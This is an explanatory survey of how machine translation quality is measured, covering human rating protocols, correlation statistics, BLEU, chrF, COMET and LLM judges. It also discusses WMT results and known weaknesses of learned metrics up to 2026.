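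The experiment doesn't show that RATE is a better protocol than ESA, because the professionals had more skill, more time and twice the hourly pay, and nobody rated the texts under both protocols. Popov and colleagues suspect that the choice of raters matters more than the protocol, which fits the large difference between the two groups that used ESA. Most of the researchers also work for Yandex, whose system was one of the eight systems.

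### One bad system and a near-perfect correlation

With human scores in hand, researchers need a number for how well a metric follows them. For many years WMT used the Pearson correlation across systems. If h is a system's human score, m its metric score, and h̄ and m̄ are the averages over all systems, then:

r = Σ(h − h̄)(m − m̄) / √(Σ(h − h̄)² × Σ(m − m̄)²)

A system adds to the numerator if its human and metric scores are both above average or both below average, and subtracts from it if one is above and the other below. The result lies between −1 and 1. Because the formula multiplies distances from the average, a system far from the others affects the result much more than they do.

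An invented example with five systems shows how much more:

| System | Human score | BLEU |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 70 | 30.2 |
| B | 71 | 29.8 |
| C | 72 | 30.1 |
| D | 73 | 29.9 |
| E | 40 | 15.0 |

For A to D alone, the average human score is 71.5 and the average BLEU score is 30. The four products are −0.3, 0.1, 0.05 and −0.15, which add up to −0.3. The sums of squares are 5 and 0.1, so r = −0.3/√0.5, or about −0.42. BLEU tends to rank these four systems in the wrong order.

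With E included, the averages drop to 65.2 and 27, so A to D are all above average on both scores and E is far below on both. The products add up to 377.7, of which E supplies 302.4, and r rises to about 0.996. The rise reflects how much worse E is than the other four, which anyone could see by reading a few sentences. BLEU is no better at comparing A, B, C and D than it was before E was included.

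Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020) showed in *Tangled up in BLEU* that this happens in real evaluations. They reanalysed the data from WMT's 2019 metrics task, in which the human scores came from direct assessment. To find outliers, they measured each system's distance from the median human score for its language pair. They divided that distance by 1.483 times the median distance, which one extreme system can hardly change, and treated any system with a result above 2.5 as an outlier. In the example, the median score is 71 and the median distance is 1. E is 31 points from the median, which gives 20.9, while none of the others exceeds 1.4.

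For English to German, removing the outliers lowered BLEU's correlation with the human scores from 0.97 to 0.81. The higher figure made BLEU look almost as good as a human evaluation, largely because BLEU scores separated very poor systems from the rest. An unusual system can also lower a correlation if the metric scores it inaccurately, as happened with the partly human entry in the 2005 evaluation that Callison-Burch and colleagues examined.

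Mathur and colleagues also examined a result from the same year, in which correlations dropped, sometimes below zero, when the organisers kept only the few best systems for a language pair. Mathur and colleagues repeated the calculation on equally small groups from the middle and bottom of the ranking and found similar instability. A correlation over four or five systems with similar scores varies widely wherever they rank, so the drop was not evidence that metrics are especially unreliable for good systems.

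Their last analysis compared systems two at a time, which is closer to what a developer does when deciding whether to keep a change. When one system led another by up to three BLEU points, human raters found it significantly better only about half the time. In the remaining cases, they either saw no reliable difference or preferred the other system. Many papers have claimed progress based on gains of one or two points.

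A developer can demand a larger lead before accepting a change. This lets through fewer changes that people wouldn't notice, but it also rejects some real improvements. Mathur and colleagues advised researchers to remove outliers before calculating correlations, replace BLEU with newer metrics, and support important conclusions with human evaluation when the metric difference is small.

The warning about outliers applies again to data from 2026. Previously, only 18 systems, chosen by metric, received human evaluation, which excluded many of the weakest. If nearly every submission now receives human scores, the data may include more very poor systems, and a metric could get a high Pearson correlation by giving them low scores.

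### Counting pairs of systems

Pairwise accuracy is the share of system pairs that a metric puts in the same order as the human scores, regardless of the distances between scores. Systems A to D form six pairs. BLEU orders two of them correctly, B against C and B against D, for an accuracy of 33 percent. Adding E creates four more pairs, all of which BLEU orders correctly, so its accuracy rises to 60 percent. One bad system still makes the metric look better, but it can't make a failing metric look nearly perfect.

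The older Kendall correlation (τ, "tau") uses the same counts. It subtracts the pairs in the wrong order from those in the right order and divides by the number of pairs, which gives −0.33 for the four systems and 0.2 for all five. When scores can be equal, a common version is:

τ_b = (C − D) / √((C + D + T_h) × (C + D + T_m))

C is the number of pairs that are in the same order in the human and metric scores, and D is the number in the opposite order. T_h is the number of pairs tied only in the human scores, and T_m is the number tied only in the metric scores. Zouhar and colleagues used this version to measure how stable their rankings were.

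Both measures treat every pair alike. If raters give two systems 84.1 and 84.0 points, the order is probably chance, yet a metric that reverses it loses as much credit as one that puts E above D. Soft pairwise accuracy corrects this by taking into account how certain each order is. For each pair of systems, a program runs a permutation test: it repeatedly swaps the two systems' scores on randomly chosen segments and counts how often the first system's lead is at least as large as in the real data. That share is the p-value. A value near 0 means that the first system is clearly better, one near 0.5 that the two are indistinguishable, and one near 1 that the second is clearly better. The program does this once with the human scores and once with the metric's, and the metric's credit for the pair is:

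1 − |p_human − p_metric|

Soft pairwise accuracy is averaged over all pairs of systems. Suppose that for one pair the human p-value is 0.45, weak evidence that the first system is better, and the metric's p-value is 0.55, weak evidence that the second is better. Plain pairwise accuracy scores this pair 0, but soft pairwise accuracy scores it 0.90. If the metric's p-value were 0.01, plain accuracy would be 1 because the order is right. Soft accuracy would be only 0.56, because the metric's scores would show a clear difference where the human ratings show almost none. WMT used soft pairwise accuracy to compare metrics on whole systems in 2025.

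### Agreement on single segments

The measures so far work at system level, where each system has one human score and one metric score. At segment level, researchers check whether the metric scores the better of two translations of the same paragraph higher. This matters to anyone who uses a metric to find bad translations or to choose among several candidates. A metric whose errors average out over a test set can still do poorly at segment level.

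Comparing translations of the same source prevents a metric from getting credit for recognizing which texts are hard to translate. All systems tend to score lower on harder paragraphs, so a program that predicts translation quality from the source text alone could correlate with human scores across a whole test set. Kocmi and colleagues used such a program to find difficult texts for the 2025 test set. The program could not rank translations of the same paragraph, because it would give them all the same score.

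Ties are far more common at the segment level. Two translations without errors both score 0 under MQM, but a learned metric might give them 0.90 and 0.89, and such metrics almost never produce exact ties. WMT's 2025 segment-level measure therefore counted a metric as correct on a pair of translations if its scores ranked them in the same order as the human scores, or if both the metric and human scores were tied. Metric scores counted as tied if they differed by less than a threshold, chosen for each metric to maximise its accuracy.

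For example, take three translations with MQM scores of 0, 0 and 5 and metric scores of 0.90, 0.89 and 0.70. Without a threshold, the metric gets two of the three pairs right. With a threshold of 0.02, it gets all three. This slightly overstates the metric's accuracy, because the threshold is fitted to the same human scores used to evaluate the metric.

WMT26 announced that it would judge metrics by their correlation with contrastive ESA scores at both the system and segment levels. The segment-level correlations will be harder to interpret. In the larger test by Zouhar and colleagues, two professional translators who saw three translations per screen still differed by an average of 17 points on the same translation. Even a metric that perfectly predicted the average score of many raters would often be far from an individual rater's score.

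## How BLEU and other metrics compare with human judgement

BLEU once did very well in WMT's yearly tests of metrics. *To Ship or Not to Ship* (Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues, 2021) averages its Pearson correlations with human scores for whole systems over each year's language pairs. The average was 0.910 in 2017 and 0.955 in 2018, then fell to 0.906 in 2019 and 0.837 in 2020. Removing outliers lowered the 2020 figure to 0.740.

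Even in its best year, BLEU did not beat chrF, a metric that is just as cheap. Because chrF counts character sequences, it gives partial credit to a word with the right stem and the wrong ending. The usual formula is:

chrF = 5PR / (4P + R)

P is the share of the output's character sequences that occur in the reference, and R is the share of the reference's character sequences that occur in the output. Both are averages over sequences of one to six characters. The formula gives more weight to R, so omissions lower the score more than additions do. In 2018 chrF and BLEU had almost the same correlation with human judgement, with 0.959 for chrF, but in 2019 chrF had 0.948 and BLEU 0.906. Kocmi and colleagues found no year in which BLEU had the higher correlation.

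### Why BLEU had good years

A correlation depends on the systems as well as the metric. Suppose that a metric's score for a system equals the system's true quality plus an error that comes from wording, such as a lucky choice of the same synonyms as the reference. If these errors have nothing to do with quality, the correlation is:

r = σ_q / √(σ_q² + σ_w²)

Here σ_q is the standard deviation of the systems' true quality, which measures how widely they are spread, and σ_w is the standard deviation of the wording errors. Some invented values show the effect:

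| Spread of the systems (σ_q) | Crude metric (σ_w = 1) | Better metric (σ_w = 0.5) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.71 |

Each metric is the same in every row. The crude metric looks almost as accurate as the better one when some systems are good and others are bad, but it does much worse when the systems are similar in quality.

Strong systems are often close together in this sense. They make few serious mistakes, so most of the differences between their translations are choices among acceptable wordings, which raise or lower BLEU depending on whether they match what one translator happened to write. The model makes BLEU look better than it is because it treats wording errors as random, while the Systran results showed that BLEU can be biased against a whole type of system.

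### Thousands of pairs of systems

WMT's metrics tasks covered about 170 systems a year. Kocmi and colleagues worked at Microsoft, where paid bilingual raters had used direct assessment to score 2.3 million translated sentences from 4,380 systems between mid-2018 and early 2021. The systems covered 101 languages and 232 translation directions, nearly all to or from English.

Kocmi and colleagues tested 12 metrics on 3,344 pairs of systems. COMET did best overall, and chrF did best among the overlap metrics. The table gives their pairwise accuracy in percent. The p-values come from the human scores.

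| Pairs included | Number | COMET | chrF | BLEU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 3,344 | 83.4 | 75.6 | 74.6 |
| p below 0.05 | 1,717 | 96.5 | 89.5 | 88.2 |
| p below 0.001 | 1,176 | 99.2 | 96.2 | 94.6 |
| p between 0.001 and 0.05 | 541 | 90.6 | 75.0 | 74.3 |

The figures for all pairs understate every metric's accuracy, because they include systems that the raters could hardly tell apart. When the raters found a very clear difference, with p below 0.001, BLEU's accuracy was less than five points below COMET's. As the simple model predicts, the gap was wider, at 16 points, when they found a smaller but still significant difference. In those cases, BLEU was wrong about one pair in four, compared with one in ten for COMET.

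BLEU ranked the two systems in the opposite order from the raters for 203 of the 1,717 pairs of systems with a significant difference. In half of those cases, BLEU gave the system the raters ranked lower a score at least 1.3 points higher.

COMET's advantage over BLEU did not come only from its training data. COMET was trained on WMT's ratings of news translations, so Kocmi and colleagues removed every comparison that used a recent WMT test set. They also separately analysed news translated into languages that WMT's raters had not covered. There, COMET agreed with human judgement on which system was better for 97.3 percent of system pairs, compared with 89.9 percent for BLEU.

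The gap varied with the language and the text. For translation into Chinese, Japanese and Korean, COMET ordered 40 of 44 pairs correctly, chrF 39 and BLEU 35. On transcripts of parliamentary discussions, COMET got 73 of 78 pairs right, BLEU 48 and chrF only 45, not much better than chance. Kocmi and colleagues suspected that overlap metrics could not match the broken sentences of real speech with a fluent reference.

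Some of the comparisons also favored BLEU because Microsoft's developers used it to decide which new models to send to the raters. A better model with a lower BLEU score would usually have been discarded without a human evaluation. Among 161 pairs of successive Microsoft systems, BLEU had the highest accuracy of any metric, 99.4 percent, with COMET at 98.1. In 246 comparisons with other companies' systems, which had not been filtered this way, BLEU's accuracy fell to 90.7 percent, while COMET's was 98.4.

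BLEU's record at comparing versions of one system looks good partly because nobody checked the versions it rejected, which weakens the case for it as a safe way to make such comparisons. Kocmi and colleagues called their evidence indirect, since the successive versions may have been easy to tell apart. Nearly every metric scored above 95 percent on them. Settling the question would require human ratings of the rejected versions.

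"To Ship or Not to Ship" (Kocmi et al., 2021) recommends COMET as the main metric, with chrF as a second metric and for languages that COMET doesn't support. It advises against using BLEU. The study had little data on low-resource languages, and only 90 of its system pairs translated between two languages other than English.

### Expert raters and the case against BLEU

The accuracy figures are valid only if the raters were right. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, using output from the top systems at WMT 2020 for two language pairs. They had professional translators mark errors under MQM with the whole document in view. The experts ranked the systems in a substantially different order from WMT's crowd workers and clearly preferred the human translations to the machine ones.

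Changing the raters also changed the standing of the metrics. Some metrics that compare texts using embeddings, the lists of numbers a neural network uses to represent meaning, did better than the crowd workers. Such a metric would have lost credit in a test against the crowd's scores wherever it agreed with the experts rather than the crowd. According to Kocmi and colleagues, Freitag's team was also concerned that the crowd workers preferred literal translations. More ratings from the same kind of rater would not correct such a preference.

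WMT's metrics task then collected its own expert MQM ratings. In 2022 these covered news, social media, online shopping and chat, and the organisers tested metrics on whole systems and single segments. In *Results of WMT22 Metrics Shared Task*, Freitag, Rei and colleagues (2022) concluded that neural metrics are better and more robust than BLEU, and recommended that researchers stop using BLEU.

By 2024 there was a new reason to doubt learned metrics, which had been trained on ratings of older translation systems, because LLMs might make different kinds of mistakes. *Are LLMs Breaking MT Metrics?* (2024) reports tests with English to German, English to Spanish and Japanese to Chinese. Metrics trained on human ratings performed well, as they had the year before, including on translations by LLMs. The evidence for learned metrics looked strong, but the tests covered only three language pairs,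 all between widely used languages.

### The 2025 results

The 2025 task was much broader, with 16 language pairs, including English to Bhojpuri, Maasai and Egyptian Arabic, and output from around 20 systems for each. The organisers compared 48 metrics with the human ratings. As well as metrics from the competing teams, they tested 12 general-purpose LLMs, which received a short instruction and no examples.

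The table gives averages from *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* over the 14 language pairs that had references. The system-level figures are soft pairwise accuracy. The segment-level figures are the share of pairs of translations that a metric ordered correctly, with credit for ties.

| Metric | How it works | System level | Segment level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
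| GPT-4.1 | LLM judge, no reference | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| TASER-Ref | LLM judge, with reference | 0.846 | 0.549 |
| Claude 4 | LLM judge, no reference | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| YiSi-1 | Compares embeddings with the reference | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| chrF | Counts character sequences | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| BLEU | Counts word sequences | 0.770 | 0.543 |
| MetricX-25-Ref | Learned, with reference | 0.727 | 0.539 |
| COMET-22 | Learned, with reference | 0.709 | 0.539 |
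| CometKiwi-22 | Learned, no reference | 0.526 | 0.484 |

At system level, the best LLM judges beat BLEU by about 0.08, but BLEU beat COMET-22, one of the best-known metrics meant to replace it, by 0.06. This was three years after WMT's organisers told researchers to stop using BLEU.

No metric did well at segment level. The best, YiSi-1, had an accuracy of 0.558, only slightly above BLEU's 0.543. One of the organisers' control programs used only the source text, so it gave all translations of a paragraph the same score and was right only when the human scores were tied. Its accuracy was 0.193, so about 19 percent of the pairs were ties. A metric that ranked translations at random, without ties, would get half of the remaining pairs right, for an accuracy of about 0.40. BLEU and YiSi-1 were better than that, but not by much.

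Claude 4 was among the best at ranking systems but scored below 0.40 at segment level, probably because an LLM judge often gives several translations the same round number, and a tie counts as a mistake whenever the human rater preferred one of them. Averaged over a whole test set, coarse scores can still produce a good ranking.

chrF's result has not gone unnoticed. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) describes it as among the strongest metrics at WMT25 and uses it alongside learned metrics and an LLM judge. That description fits the segment-level results best, where chrF came second.

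### Why the order changed

Lavie and colleagues called the strength of the older metrics surprising and left it partly unexplained. To check whether soft pairwise accuracy was responsible, they first replaced it with plain pairwise accuracy. BLEU's score fell from 0.770 to 0.767 and COMET-22's from 0.709 to 0.701, so the choice of measure made little difference.

Some of the translation systems had trained on learned metrics, and those metrics tended to overrate them. When the organisers kept only general-purpose LLMs and public translation services, which were unlikely to have trained on the metrics, COMET-22 rose to 0.770 and BLEU stayed at 0.769. This explains why COMET-22 had scored below BLEU, but it does not restore the clear lead COMET-22 had in 2021. GPT-4.1 still led both by 0.07.

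The systems also varied more in quality than in earlier years, because the task included languages that many of them could barely translate. Wide differences in quality make it easier for a crude metric to agree with human judgement, as they did in the years when BLEU performed well. Lavie and colleagues listed this variety as a possible cause, along with longer segments, harder texts and fewer segments for each language pair, but they did not test how much each contributed.

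Reference quality also affected metric accuracy. Human raters ranked the reference alone at the top for some language pairs, but around the middle of the ranking for English to Russian, English to Chinese and Czech to German. BLEU's average system-level accuracy was 0.151 lower for the second group than for the first, and chrF's was 0.152 lower. The drop was only 0.043 for COMET-22, which also uses the source text, and 0.030 for GPT-4.1.

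Reference quality can't explain every difference between the two groups, however. Several small LLM judges gained between 0.16 and 0.20 in the second group without ever seeing the reference. They may handle Russian, Chinese and German better than Estonian or Icelandic. Still, an evaluator with a mediocre reference has good reason to distrust BLEU and chrF, even if both did well on average.

Unfamiliar languages also led to errors that automatic metrics missed. Some systems translated into Modern Standard Arabic instead of Egyptian Arabic, or wrote Serbian in Latin letters when the task required Cyrillic. Lavie and colleagues tested how well each metric picked out translations that a human rater had scored below 10 out of 100. The figures are F1 scores in percent, which are high only if a metric finds most of these bad translations and wrongly flags few others.

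| Rater or metric | Egyptian Arabic | Bhojpuri | Serbian |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Second human rater | 98 | 78 | 86 |
| Claude 4 | 77 | 61 | 73 |
| GPT-4.1 | 84 | 39 | 74 |
| COMET-22 | 79 | 30 | 42 |
| chrF | 80 | 36 | 17 |
| BLEU | 80 | 39 | 18 |
| Control program that saw only the source | 76 | 18 | 8 |

The control program scored 76 on Arabic without reading any of the translations, so the other Arabic scores are less impressive than they look. Flagging nearly everything worked because so many of the Arabic translations were bad. That strategy fails for Serbian, where both overlap metrics did very poorly and the two large LLMs came closest to the second human rater.

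### What noisy ratings leave undecided

Random errors in the human scores make good and bad metrics look more alike. In the simple model, if σ_h is the standard deviation of the raters' errors, every metric's correlation shrinks by the same factor:

σ_q / √(σ_q² + σ_h²)

When the spread of the systems' quality and the spread of the raters' errors are both 1, the errors multiply each metric's correlation with human ratings by 0.71. The crude metric's correlation drops from 0.71 to 0.50 and the better metric's from 0.89 to 0.63, so the gap between them shrinks from 0.19 to 0.13. A small measured gap may therefore mean that two metrics are about equally good, or that the ratings are too inaccurate to separate them.

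The 2020 figures may be an example. After the outliers were removed, the best metric, a learned one called ESIM, had a correlation with human ratings of 0.770, only 0.03 above BLEU, compared with a lead of 0.07 when they were included. Under the simple model, the gap should have widened because the remaining systems were closer together. But Freitag's experts disagreed with the crowd ratings from that year, so those ratings were a poor basis for choosing between metrics.

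Mistakes in a metric's scores can matter just as much. In 2020, COMET seemed to do worse than most other learned metrics, with a correlation of 0.853. Kocmi and colleagues traced this to one English-to-Chinese system that the submitted COMET scores did not cover properly. Without English to Chinese, COMET's correlation was 0.908, the highest of all the metrics.

The small segment-level differences in the 2025 results should be treated with similar caution. Significance tests put YiSi-1 in the first group and BLEU in the sixth, but they used only the first set of human ratings because the second arrived too late for a full analysis. Raters also agreed only weakly with one another for Chinese and Japanese. A segment-level lead of 0.015 over BLEU is therefore weak grounds for choosing a metric, but GPT-4.1's system-level lead of 0.08 over BLEU is harder to dismiss.

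One way to judge how well a metric agrees with human raters is to treat a second group of raters as if they were a metric and measure how well they match the first. *Has Machine Translation Evaluation Achieved Human Parity?* (2025) applies this to several WMT test sets and rating protocols. An earlier attempt compared metrics with only one set of human ratings, which performed very poorly, probably because the annotation was of low quality, so beating those raters would have been weak evidence of a metric's quality.

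### Compact models in 2026

In 2025, only large LLM judges beat BLEU at ranking systems. The five smallest judges the organisers tested, with seven or eight billion parameters each, scored between 0.527 and 0.667, below BLEU's 0.770. One team used a program to improve the instructions for Gemma 3, an open model with 27 billion parameters, and reached 0.760.

The main finding of the 2026 task, according to the subtitle of the organisers' paper, is that "Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators" (conference programme on Machine Translate's *WMT26*, 2026). Users can download an open model and run it on their own computers, so they need not send confidential texts to an outside company, and the provider can't change the model between two evaluations.

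*CompactQE* (2026), a separate study, supports the same conclusion. It used open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters and no reference translations. Given one instruction, each model produced a score, a list of errors in the MQM format, suggested corrections and a revised translation. At system level, the models' scores agreed with human judgement better than older neural metrics did, and better than human annotators agreed with one another. This is a strong result for ranking systems, but it doesn't establish that the scores for single segments are reliable.

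Large commercial models can also be cheap to use as judges. For WMT26, Garland and Berger asked OpenAI's GPT-5.4 only for a score, with no list of errors or explanation, and turned off its step-by-step reasoning. They sent up to 20 segments at a time, and scoring the official test data took about 68 million input tokens and 11 million output tokens.

It is less clear how well any of this works for languages with very little text. The 2026 task added Ladin, Ligurian and Northern Sámi. Garland and Berger entered a second version of their system that used a newer model for those three languages, because they could not tell in advance which would do better. Nobody on the team spoke Northern Sámi. To test their instructions, they took 2,000 existing segments and damaged half of them with random punctuation errors, missing words and stray source text. They acknowledged that this was far from equivalent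 to real development data.

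## How COMET and other learned metrics work and fail

BLEU and chrF match strings of words or characters. COMET (Crosslingual Optimized Metric for Evaluation of Translation) instead compares numerical representations of whole texts and learns from past human ratings which differences matter. Rei, Stewart and colleagues built the first version at the translation company Unbabel and described it in *COMET* (2020).

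### From three texts to one score

COMET processes the source, the system's output and a reference in the same way. A tokeniser first splits the text into words and parts of words. An encoder, a neural network called XLM-RoBERTa, then turns each piece into a vector, which in the 2020 version of COMET is a list of 768 numbers. The encoder was previously trained on text in about 100 languages to predict hidden pieces from the rest. This training tends to give similar vectors to words used in similar ways, even across languages.

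Each layer of the encoder produces its own vector for every piece. COMET takes a weighted average of the layers, with weights learned in training, because the last layer alone often gives worse results. It then averages over all the pieces. This leaves one vector for each text: s for the source, h for the output and r for the reference. COMET combines them into one long vector:

x = [h; r; h ⊙ s; h ⊙ r; |h − s|; |h − r|]

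The semicolons join lists end to end, ⊙ multiplies two vectors position by position, and the bars give the size of the difference at each position. Each text's vector has 768 numbers, so x, which joins six vectors, has 4,608. The products and differences make it easy to find where the output departs from the source or the reference. The source vector appears only in these products and differences. When Rei and colleagues also included it on its own, results improved for only eight of 18 language pairs, and the Kendall correlation for those eight rose by an average of 0.0009.

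A small network converts x into a predicted score, ŷ. Training adjusts the network to reduce the mean squared error over N translations, where y is the human score:

L = (1/N) × Σ(ŷᵢ − yᵢ)²

If the human score is 0.8 and the prediction is 0.6, that translation adds 0.04 to the sum. An error twice as large adds four times as much. Rei and colleagues adjusted only the small network during the first pass through the data. After that, they also adjusted the encoder, in smaller steps so it would not lose what it had already learned about languages.

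### How a paraphrase gets credit

The earlier bridge example shows what the vectors can add. Its reference was "The committee approved the plan for a new bridge". Suppose each vector had only two numbers, one for the topic and one for the decision, and the reference's vector was (0.9, 0.8). This vector and the others below are invented.

| Output | BLEU | Vector | Difference from the reference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
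| The panel backed the proposal to build a new bridge | 26 | (0.8, 0.7) | (0.1, 0.1) |
| The committee rejected the plan for a new bridge | 71 | (0.9, −0.6) | (0.0, 1.4) |

A network trained on many rated translations can learn that a difference of 1.4 in the second position is associated with low ratings, while differences of 0.1 hardly matter. It would then score the paraphrase higher than the reversed sentence, although BLEU scores the reversed sentence much higher.

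Real vectors have no position reserved for decisions, so COMET relies on the encoder to give "approved" and "rejected" clearly different vectors. Because the two words occur in very similar sentences, their vectors may be close, and COMET can then miss the error too.

### Training data and first results

Rei and colleagues trained three versions. COMET-HTER predicted how much editing a translation needed, using 173,000 examples from information technology and the life sciences. COMET-MQM predicted MQM scores and had only 12,000 examples, all from customer support chats. COMET-RANK used pairs of translations from WMT in which raters preferred one, h⁺, to the other, h⁻. Its training loss has one term for the source and one for the reference. The term for the reference is:

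max(0, d(r, h⁺) − d(r, h⁻) + ε)

Here d is the distance between two vectors. The term is zero when the better translation is closer to the reference than the worse one by at least the margin ε. Otherwise, training moves the vectors to widen the difference between the two distances.

The table gives segment-level results for translation from English in the 2019 WMT data. The figures are a form of Kendall correlation.

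| Target language | BLEU | chrF | COMET-HTER | COMET-MQM | COMET-RANK |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| German | 0.248 | 0.321 | 0.383 | 0.398 | 0.427 |
| Finnish | 0.395 | 0.518 | 0.560 | 0.567 | 0.664 |
| Russian | 0.469 | 0.548 | 0.539 | 0.615 | 0.580 |
| Chinese | 0.235 | 0.241 | 0.380 | 0.378 | 0.449 |

COMET-MQM matched or beat COMET-HTER on most languages despite training on a fourteenth as much data, which suggests that much of the metric's accuracy comes from the encoder's earlier training. COMET-RANK had an advantage because it trained on the same kind of ratings as the test used.

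*Unbabel's Participation in the WMT20 Metrics Shared Task* (2020) added a version of COMET that predicts direct assessment (DA) scores. The 2022 model, wmt22-comet-da, also predicts DA scores but uses a larger encoder. It appears in the WMT25 results as COMET-22.

### CometKiwi, xCOMET, MetricX and GEMBA

| Metric | Input besides the output | How it produces a score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| COMET-22 | Source and reference | Network trained on human ratings |
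| CometKiwi | Source | Network trained on human ratings |
| xCOMET | Source, and a reference if there is one | Trained network that also marks errors |
| MetricX-24 Hybrid | Source, reference or both | Network trained on human ratings |
| GEMBA-ESA | Source | General-purpose LLM with a written instruction |

CometKiwi does quality estimation, which means it scores a translation against the source without using a reference. A poor reference therefore cannot distort its scores, but with no correct translation to compare with the output, CometKiwi depends more on the source being right. At WMT25, the source for spoken texts was an automatic transcript with errors, and *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* warned that a system that corrected those errors might lose points for departing from the transcript.

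xCOMET marks stretches of the output as errors and gives each a severity. An editor can check a marked phrase, whereas a bare COMET score gives no reason. For its 2026 error-marking task, WMT (2026) planned to use xCOMET as a baseline alongside four LLMs, including Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra. The organisers convert any entry's marked errors into a score:

score = max(0, 100 − 10 × (major errors) − 2.5 × (minor errors))

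Two major errors and three minor ones therefore give a score of 72.5. Omissions leave no text in the output to mark, so entrants report them in a separate field.

MetricX is a family of metrics from Google. The 2025 version is built on Gemma 3, an open language model with 12 billion parameters. Its developers modified the model to predict a score instead of generating text, and trained it on DA and MQM ratings from WMT 2015 to 2023 (Knowles, Larkin and Lo, 2025, *MSLC25*).

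GEMBA needs no training on ratings. Its ESA version prompts an LLM to rate translations as people do under ESA, and it works better when the LLM knows the language well. WMT25 used GPT-4.1 and Command A as judges, and Command A scored the human reference for Icelandic 15 points lower than GPT-4.1 did. Human raters ranked that reference first, about ten points ahead of the best machine translation system. Kocmi and colleagues suspected that Command A underrated it, because its developers had not optimised it for Icelandic.

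LLM judges usually assess every aspect of a translation in one prompt. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) splits the assessment into three passes: accuracy, where the model receives the source and the output; fluency, which requires only the output; and consistency of names and terms, which requires the whole document.

### Wrong numbers and unfamiliar text

A mistranslated dose or date can matter more than several awkward sentences, but it may change only one piece of a long text. Because COMET averages over all the pieces, the error can have little effect on the resulting vector. In *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Amrhein and Sennrich (2022) used COMET to choose among many candidate translations between English and German, and found that it was not sensitive enough to wrong numbers and names.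 Training it on additional artificial examples did not fully remove the weakness.

A learned metric can also lose accuracy on kinds of text that its training ratings did not cover. In *Fine-Tuned Machine Translation Metrics Struggle in Unseen Domains*, Zouhar, Ding and colleagues (2024) collected MQM ratings of biomedical translations for 11 language pairs. Metrics trained on human ratings lost substantially more accuracy on this text than overlap metrics did. They also lost more than metrics that use a pre-trained encoder without training on ratings, so learning from ratings of other texts seems to be part of the problem.

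*Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026) tested an even more unusual case, translations of Ancient Greek medical writing by Galen, a physician of the Roman period. Two passages were catastrophic failures, with human scores 56.7 points below the rest, but their COMET scores were only 4.8 percent lower. COMET still ranked the passages relatively well. Treating a single score as a grade is risky, though, because a user who saw only the score for a failed passage would have had little reason to worry.

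Metrics make a different error with creative or idiomatic translation. *Omnilingual MT* (2026) found that automatic scores agreed with human judgements in most cases, but that metrics tended to overrate literal translations. In *Beyond Literal Mapping*, Tian, Wang and colleagues collected 7,530 human scores for translations of non-literal language, such as that in social media and literature. Traditional metrics scored these translations inaccurately. LLM judges also had problems, including inconsistent scores and training data that predated some expressions.

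### Nonsense and empty translations

Most tests of metrics use good translation systems, so they give little evidence about how metrics score very bad output. To get such output, Knowles and colleagues saved a Japanese-to-Chinese system at six points in its training, from an early stage when it produced repetitive nonsense to a later one when it was mediocre. They then used the WMT25 metrics to score news translations from all six versions.

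CometKiwi-22 and MetricX-25 both had trouble ordering the worst versions. UvA-MT, which uses the probability an LLM assigns to a translation, scored the nonsense about as high as translations from the good systems at WMT. Using such a metric to guide a new system could reward it for nonsense at the start of training.

Knowles and colleagues also paired an empty source and an empty reference with real Chinese text as the output. BLEU gives such output zero because nothing matches. UvA-MT and Polycand-2, a COMET-based metric, gave some of the longer texts scores near the middle of their range for real systems. The test had only ten examples of each length, but it is easy to repeat. A simple program can catch empty segments before any metric scores them.

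### Scores that depend on the set-up

Several models share the name COMET and give different scores, so the name alone does not identify a metric. Zouhar, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET*, found that using an old version of the software or a different numerical precision could also change the scores. A developer who upgrades the software between two evaluations might mistake a resulting rise in score for progress. The researchers released sacreCOMET, a tool that prints a signature with the model and software settings, as SacreBLEU does for BLEU.

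The writing system can also change a score. In *Making COMET Comparable Across Scripts*, Salvin and Hingmire (2026) took 1,400 rated translations from English into each of five Indian languages and used a program to rewrite the translations and references in Latin letters. The wording stayed the same, so they kept the human ratings. They scored everything with wmt22-comet-da on a scale from 0 to 100. One Malayalam translation, which annotators had given full marks, fell from 94.4 to 56.2.

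| Language | Average COMET, own script | Average COMET, Latin letters | Agreement with raters, own script | Agreement with raters, Latin letters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gujarati | 85.7 | 70.6 | 0.590 | 0.341 |
| Tamil | 84.9 | 77.7 | 0.629 | 0.240 |
| Malayalam | 84.1 | 70.1 | 0.651 | 0.460 |
| Marathi | 71.9 | 72.9 | 0.487 | 0.278 |
| Hindi | 71.8 | 68.3 | 0.422 | 0.230 |

Agreement is the Spearman correlation between COMET and human scores, which compares how the two order the translations. The average COMET score is a poor check. For Marathi, it rose by a point even though COMET became much worse at ordering the translations. Most of the gain came from bad translations, including one with a human score of 0 out of 25, whose COMET score rose from 36.6 to 62.7.

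Salvin and Hingmire blame COMET's tokeniser, which splits words missing from its vocabulary into short pieces that carry little information. Rewriting Tamil in Latin letters increased the number of pieces per word by 78 percent. Agreement fell by between 0.19 and 0.39 for COMET, but by less than 0.07 for BLEU and chrF, which don't use this tokeniser. The smaller drop for BLEU and chrF makes it less likely that the rewriting itself spoiled the translations, though nobody rated the rewritten text.

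The experiment is strong evidence that COMET handles romanised Indian text badly, but weaker evidence that it is unfair to Indian scripts, because scores were usually higher in the original script. Salvin and Hingmire also cite error-free Malayalam and Hindi translations of the same English sentence, which scored 95.6 and 33.0 respectively. They attribute the gap to script, but the translations also differ in language and wording. Whatever the cause, a COMET score of 85 in one language and 72 in another doesn't show that the first translation is better.

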